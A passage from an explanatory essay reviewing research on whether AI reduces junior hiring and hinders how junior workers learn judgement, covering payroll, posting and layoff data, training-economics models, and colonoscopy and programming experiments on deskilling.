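The decline in junior employment began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger can't test the cause directly, but they suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If those employers overestimated AI, some of these jobs could return.

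In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) found no such difference between firms. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Employment of early-career workers also fell in exposed occupations, but it fell just as much at workplaces that didn't encourage chatbot use as at those that did. Chatbot users didn't earn more or work different hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%.

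Employers' expectations could explain why the Danish and American results differ. If Danish firms without chatbots also hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to do the work later, comparing them with firms that had chatbots would show no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that anticipation would have this effect on their estimates. The studies also define adoption differently. The Danish study counts firms that encourage staff to use chatbots, while the American study counts firms that recruit someone to build AI into their work, which takes much more commitment. The Danish data also end before capable agents became common.

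The Danish survey does show the content of jobs changing. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI programmes said they had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, compared with 8% elsewhere. Some of these tasks, such as reviewing the quality of AI output, belong to the decision role, but the new tasks had not raised pay by the end of 2024.

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses 154 million employment records and 1.25 billion job postings from 41 countries. It compares foreign branches of companies that had adopted AI with similar branches of other companies. Juniors became a smaller share of staff at the adopters, mainly because senior employment grew rather than because junior employment fell.

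The share alone can't distinguish these cases. If a branch with 40 juniors and 60 seniors hires ten more seniors, the junior share falls from 40% to 36%. It also falls to 36% if the branch hires no seniors and loses six juniors. The first change would benefit seniors without harming juniors, and it fits the judgement view well. Chandar and Klein Teeselink also found that senior employment shifted towards occupations exposed to AI, as we would expect if AI makes experienced people more valuable. Chandar also co-wrote the ADP study, in which young people's employment in exposed jobs fell in absolute terms.

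Research on earlier forms of AI supports the bundling view's claim that how automation is spread across a job matters. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that firms needed fewer people in an occupation when its tasks were more exposed to AI on average. But when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, workers could put more effort into the others, which offset some of the loss. Overall employment changed only modestly because firms that adopted AI became more productive and grew.

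### Unemployment and the mix of occupations

If firms have stopped hiring beginners, unemployment among recent graduates might rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the monthly American household survey up to August 2026. They concentrated on the summer, when new graduates start looking for work and their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

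Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. Including graduates who want a job but aren't actively looking for one raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase.

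That doesn't contradict the ADP result, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop is not unemployed. If many graduates were in this position, a larger share of them would be in jobs that don't require a degree. That share has risen only slightly in three years, according to *Class of 2026*, a report by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank.

Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the four years before it, and the ADP gap was growing for most of that time. A slow deterioration since late 2022 would therefore have affected the earlier years as well and would not look like a jump. Graduate unemployment had risen by 1.6 percentage points, to 5.6%, by early 2026, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. The survey also includes few people of a given age in a given occupation, so it could miss a moderate change.

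The Budget Lab at Yale tracks whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, its researchers reported broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market the data isn't showing it*, an update in early 2026 again found broad stability, and found that people from jobs exposed to AI were not staying unemployed longer than before.

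This is good evidence against mass displacement, but weak evidence about juniors. In the ADP sample, young people in exposed jobs make up less than 6% of all workers, so the entire shortfall in their employment is about 1% of total employment. If a firm hires an experienced programmer instead of a beginner, the mix of occupations doesn't change.

A Norwegian study compared young people in occupations with high and low AI use before and after ChatGPT and found no solid evidence of displacement, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* (2026). *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), however, cites a study that found a decline among young workers in neighbouring Sweden. The findings differ even though both countries have similar economies and good records.

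### What employers ask for

*Displacement or Complementarity?* (Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan, 2025) used job postings from 2019 to March 2025 that cover nearly all American vacancies. Employers advertised fewer jobs made up of structured cognitive tasks that AI can automate, and asked for fewer skills in those jobs. They advertised more jobs in which people work together with AI, and asked for more complex skills. According to a summary of the results quoted in *The Skill Bifurcation* (2026), postings for structured, repetitive work fell by 13% after ChatGPT's launch, while demand for analytical, technical and creative work grew by 20%.

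The first result adds to the evidence against Autor and Thompson's prediction that jobs grow when they require less expertise. The second fits the judgement view. However, the study compares kinds of work rather than levels of seniority, and analytical jobs also employ junior staff.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) separates junior from senior job postings. The work that American employers advertise has become less exposed to AI. About half of this change came from advertising different jobs, and about 40% from changing what a given job involves. Employers adjusted senior hiring mainly by advertising different jobs, but in junior hiring they also changed what the jobs involved. Some firms therefore seem to be changing the work they give beginners rather than eliminating it.

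*The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites more recent data from the job site Indeed, which show that in May 2026 entry-level postings were 7.5% lower than a year earlier and senior postings were 14.7% higher. Beginners also faced competition from people with more than ten years' experience, who sent 30% of the applications for entry-level jobs. On the substitution view, AI will eventually replace people who make decisions, but the rise in senior postings gives no sign of this yet.

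The gap between junior and senior postings may be an American pattern. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* reports that across 110 economies, postings fell in occupations more exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. Postings are also an imperfect measure of hiring. AI makes advertisements easier to write, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that employers now post more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

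### Layoffs blamed on AI

The evidence that AI has caused layoffs is weaker than the evidence that it has affected hiring, though layoffs get more attention. Fortune reports that Amazon cut 16,000 jobs in one round in early 2026, bringing the total since October 2025 to over 30,000. The cuts coincided with the company's push into AI, but Amazon said it wanted to reduce bureaucracy. Critics call it "AI washing" when companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

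A company's own explanation for job cuts is weak evidence of whether AI caused them. Investors may prefer to hear that AI has made a firm more efficient than that it hired too many people or lost customers, and a firm that has replaced people with AI may not want to admit it to the remaining staff. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, called AI a convenient scapegoat and said that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. That may be right about layoffs, but Copilot had reduced junior hiring even though it couldn't do anyone's whole job.

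Broader data also suggest that most layoffs had other causes. In the ADP records, young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found no significant change in layoffs in more exposed occupations as AI spread, although the average American worker estimated a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite another study that found signs of more layoffs among California graduates in exposed jobs.

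AI may have affected employment even without layoffs. A firm that loses 15% of its staff each year can shrink by 7.5% in a year by replacing only half of those who leave. According to SIEPR, personnel executives told researchers that AI's effects show up mostly in merged roles and in hiring that doesn't happen.

### Why the studies disagree

| Data | Who is compared | Outcome | Result for young or junior workers |
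|---|---|---|---|
| US payrolls | More and less exposed occupations | Employment | 19% shortfall in exposed jobs |
| Copilot users | Firms with earlier and later software reviews | Hiring | 29% fewer technical hires, mostly juniors |
| US résumés | Firms that recruited people to build in AI, and others | Employment | 9% fall |
| Branches in 41 countries | Branches of AI adopters and others | Share of staff | Smaller share, mainly because seniors grew |
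| Danish registers | Workplaces that encourage chatbots, and others | Employment and pay | No difference |
| US household survey | Recent graduates, older graduates and young non-graduates | Unemployment | No significant rise |

Some of these results measure different things. Hiring can fall a lot before employment changes noticeably, and employment in exposed jobs can fall without anyone becoming unemployed. The results also depend on how juniors are defined. If a firm promotes a 24-year-old, she moves from junior to senior in the résumé data but stays in the young group in the payroll data.

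The results probably depend most on whether a study compares occupations or firms. Comparing occupations captures AI's effects on all employers, including those that stopped hiring because of what they expected from AI, but it also captures anything else that happened to office work after 2022. Comparing firms removes those other events but misses any effect AI had on every firm at once. This is why Humlum and Vestergaard can find the same decline as Brynjolfsson and colleagues but no link between that decline and firms' use of chatbots.

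To separate AI from the other explanations, researchers would need monthly employment records for all workers, including age and occupation, linked to when each employer began using AI and for which tasks. They would also need more cases where the timing of adoption was accidental, as with the software reviews in the Copilot study. If interest rates were responsible, junior hiring should recover as rates fall, whether or not a firm uses AI. If remote work were responsible, hiring should be weakest at firms where people work from home, even in jobs with little exposure to AI. If AI were responsible, junior hiring should fall after adoption, first in the tasks the firm gives to AI.

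Telling the five views apart would require still more detailed records. Testing the judgement view would require data on bonuses and shares. Testing the hierarchy view would require data on whether each firm's AI completes work alone or only advises. The records would also have to show who assigns the AI's work and who approves it. If firms that let software assign and approve the AI's work also began to hire fewer experienced people, that would be the first sign in employment data that the substitution view is right.

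## Whether AI stops juniors from learning to judge

The consultant who can specify and check a report in three hours probably learned how by drafting reports for someone else. If AI does the drafting, her firm saves six hours of a junior's time now, but in ten years it may have nobody who can tell a good report from a bad one. Autor asks his students whether people can gain judgement "without the sweat equity of grunt work". The five views mostly take people's skills as given, so answering his question requires models of how people learn.

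### Paying for training with routine work

Suppose a law firm spends $100,000 teaching a graduate to negotiate contracts. She is then worth $200,000 a year to any firm in the city. If her employer pays her less than that to recover the cost, a rival can offer her the full amount. The economist Gary Becker concluded that firms would underinvest in skills that are useful elsewhere.

Firms avoided this problem by having juniors do work that covered their cost while they learned. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano notes that a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. Suppose she costs the firm $200,000 a year in pay and partners' time and brings in $250,000. The firm profits even if she leaves as soon as she is trained. If AI does half of her billable work instead, she brings in $125,000, and the firm loses $75,000 a year with no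 reliable way to recover it later. It would rather hire someone a rival has trained, but its rivals have the same incentive.

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) model the bargain between one senior and one junior. The junior can't afford to buy training and can't credibly promise to pay for it later, so she works in exchange for it. The senior teaches her gradually, because she could leave once she knew everything.

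A simplified version shows what AI does to this bargain. A fully trained lawyer produces $100,000 a year, and both sides discount the future at 10% a year. During training, the partner keeps everything the junior produces. The junior can leave at any time and earn a living from what she has learned so far, so she stays only if finishing the training is worth more to her. The partner gains most by teaching her enough at the start to produce about $37,000 a year, then letting her skill grow by about 10% a year for ten years.

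If AI can do $50,000 worth of work a year for almost nothing, a junior who produces less than that is of no use to a partner. The partner has to train her to that level immediately, which leaves him less to teach her in exchange for her work.

| What a junior must produce to beat AI | Trained lawyer's output divided by that | Length of training | Value of the junior's work to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
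| $37,000 or less | 2.7 or more | 10 years | $368,000 |
| $50,000 | 2 | 6.9 years | $347,000 |
| $80,000 | 1.25 | 2.2 years | $179,000 |
| $95,000 | 1.05 | 6 months | $49,000 |

If taking on a junior costs the partner $200,000, he stops doing so somewhere between the second and third rows. But AI may also make trained lawyers more productive. If it raises their output to $200,000 while a junior must produce $50,000 to beat it, the ratio of the two is 4, and the junior's work is worth $736,000 to the partner.

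Garicano and Rayo call this ratio the expertise leverage ratio. They prove that training is at least as profitable as it was before AI whenever the ratio exceeds *e* (about 2.718). Below *e*, training gets shorter and may stop. To apply the rule, a firm would have to compare what AI produces alone with what a trained person produces using it. Most of the experiments with professionals didn't make that comparison.

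Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) lists possible remedies. Juniors could agree to work for lower pay after training, governments could offer grants or loans, and universities could train students beyond AI's level before anyone hires them. Singapore already refunds up to 90% of wage costs for certified training, according to Silicon Continent.

### Fewer places with the best mentors

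In Ide's model, learning can suffer even if no junior loses a job. Each expert who produces needs several novices to do the routine tasks, and a novice who works with an expert acquires that expert's level of skill. The novices become the next generation's experts.

In Ide's illustrative numbers, each expert needs 1.7 novices. If there are 100 experts and 100 novices, the best 59 experts employ all the novices. When AI takes over some of the routine work, each expert needs only 1.2 novices. All the novices still find work, but they are spread across the best 83 experts. The ten best experts train 12 people instead of 17, so their skills spread more slowly.

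Output rises by 68% at first, because the machines outperform novices and because more experts can produce. But growth falls from 30% to 10% a generation, which is about ten years in this example. After three generations, output is about where it would have been without the new automation, and after four it is 16% lower. Discounted at 4% a year, all present and future output is worth 17.5% less than it would have been, even before subtracting the cost of the machines.

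The best experts automate anyway because novices can pay for training only with their labour. A place with a top expert may be worth far more to a novice than her wages, but she has no savings and can offer nothing beyond working for free. The expert therefore compares the machine with the novice's labour and ignores most of what she would have learned and later taught to others.

Automation can leave novices' employment and learning intact. If it saved experts enough time to run 42% more projects, they would employ as many novices as before. Technology that creates new tasks for novices speeds up their learning, and automating tasks that teach them nothing does not harm it. The effect of automating drafting therefore depends largely on whether drafting teaches juniors anything about what makes a report good.

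There is some evidence that early mentors and workplaces matter. Ide cites research finding that economists who graduated in weak job markets started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive for years afterwards. Young engineers at a large company who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. But neither study concerns AI, and the reports that graduates are now settling for smaller firms are anecdotal.

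### Why a manager may accept the loss

People can also lose skills they already have. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker's skill, as a fraction of her potential, gradually approaches the share of her work that she does without AI, so an analyst who uses AI for half her work ends up with half her potential skill.

In one example, an AI tool helps everyone equally and a manager discounts the future at 30% a year. His best choice is to have the worker use AI for a quarter of her work. Her output rises by 19% immediately, falls below its original level after four to five years, and settles 6% below it. The manager foresees this decline but accepts it because the early gains matter more to him. A manager who discounted the future at 10% would choose half as much AI, and the worker's output would end up less than 2% below its original level. The worker may care about her skills for longer than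 her manager does, particularly if he expects to change jobs.

When a tool makes expertise less important, novices are at greater risk of never learning, because they gain a lot from the tool and use it for everything. Experienced people gain little from it and keep practising. However, the model assumes that people learn nothing from work they do with AI, and experiments can test that assumption.

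### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Doctors who perform colonoscopies record how often they find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, so their skill can be tracked. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that started using AI on some days in late 2021. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after.

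The study had no control group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients probably differed in other ways too. The study also has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the colon.

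Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. The later patients could have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors could have become less attentive in general.

All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the result concerns experts losing a skill and provides little evidence about whether juniors acquire one.

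A Norwegian trial did include juniors. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed seven inexperienced and six experienced doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
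|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, those doctors did no better or worse afterwards than before. The estimate is imprecise and compatible with a true rate after AI of about 27% to 39% for similar patients. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

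This trial had no control group either, which matters more for juniors than for experts. The juniors' last phase came about 17 months after their first on average, and one might expect them to improve in that time. If they would have improved without AI, an unchanged score means they missed some learning.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the medical journal *Endoscopy*, discusses a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues. The study found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. Weaker doctors did not improve significantly. The study covered one centre, none of the doctors were beginners, and some of the researchers had developed the AI. Together, the three studies make a general loss of skill look less likely than the Polish result alone suggested, but they don't settle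 whether AI stops juniors from learning to judge.

### Learning with help on demand

Experiments outside medicine have tested learning more directly. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. They asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse in the last round. People who ask for help may be weaker to begin with, so this doesn't clearly show that the help made them do worse.

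Caosun and Aral describe a 2026 programming experiment by Shen and Tamkin. Participants who delegated the coding to AI learned the least. Those who used AI but stayed mentally engaged learned more, though less than people who had no AI.

How people use AI also seems to matter over longer periods. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Skills generally grew more slowly among programmers whose records suggested that AI was replacing practice, except among those linked to elite competition teams. The paper attributes this exception to the teams' qualifying contests, which ban AI and so select people who used it to practise better. Juniors who produce equally good work with AI can differ in how much they have learned, and an employer may need to test them without it to find out.

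The way an AI explains its choices can also help juniors learn to judge. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 628 participants. Some received ordinary explanations of the AI's choice, while others received explanations of how that choice differed from the one a person would probably make. An ordinary explanation might tell a junior lawyer that a clause is harmful because it caps the supplier's liability. A contrastive one might add that she probably thought the cap was high enough, but that it also applies to data breaches.

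People who saw the contrastive explanations later made better decisions without AI, and their decisions with AI were no less accurate. This shows that one kind of AI help teaches more than another, but not whether either teaches as much as working alone.

### Three replies

Juniors may need less routine work to learn if AI can teach them. Ide suggests that it could give novices many examples and guidance whenever they want it, so they would depend less on working with a top expert. The contrastive explanations are a small step in this direction. But the AI has to produce the right answer, which is easier for a contract clause than for a client who hasn't worked out what she wants. A junior with a deadline may also prefer to take the AI's answer rather than spend time learning how to reach it.

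Juniors may instead need different skills, which they could learn by checking AI's work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches a call-centre career in which a new employee starts by supervising a voice agent, then moves on to difficult cases, quality evaluation, designing the AI's conversations and finally managing operations. But her supervision is worth paying for only if she is skilled enough to spot the AI's mistakes. Garicano calls this level of skill the supervision threshold, and people below it compete with AI but cannot oversee it. The Indian paper leaves open whether firms will invest in these careers or hire fewer juniors.

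The most radical reply is that AI may learn to judge before experts become scarce. In Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person*, Garicano expects even cautious fields to switch to unsupervised AI eventually, unless the law requires a person. A shortage of reviewers would then do little harm, because AI would be doing their work. The losses in Ide's example take about 30 years to outweigh the gains, which makes this timing plausible.

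Relying on this is risky, however, because training too few juniors is a worse mistake than training too many. Firms that train juniors they turn out not to need waste some money and some years of the juniors' time. But if firms stop training and AI still needs supervision in 2040, they can't quickly produce people with ten years' experience.

### How a shortage would show up

Existing data make it hard to tell whether AI stops juniors from learning to judge. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that large-scale records of AI use show how people apply the skills they have, while controlled studies measure learning, but only on a small scale. The decline in junior hiring is a warning sign, but it doesn't show what the remaining juniors learn.

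Data on the pay and number of reviewers could eventually provide evidence. If AI makes good reviewers more valuable, both should rise. In a shortage, pay would rise while the number of qualified people fell, and firms would take longer to fill senior posts. Reviewers trained since AI arrived might also miss more mistakes than earlier ones did at the same stage of their careers. If becoming a senior takes ten years, the people firms didn't hire in 2023 won't be missing from senior posts until about 2033.

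Two other kinds of data could give an earlier warning. Ide recommends tracking which firms and mentors juniors end up with, as well as how many find jobs. Employers and professional bodies could also give each year's juniors the same test, without AI, after two years of work, and compare their results with those of people who trained before AI or with little use of it. If the newer juniors were worse at spotting errors in a finished draft, firms would know years before having to promote them.
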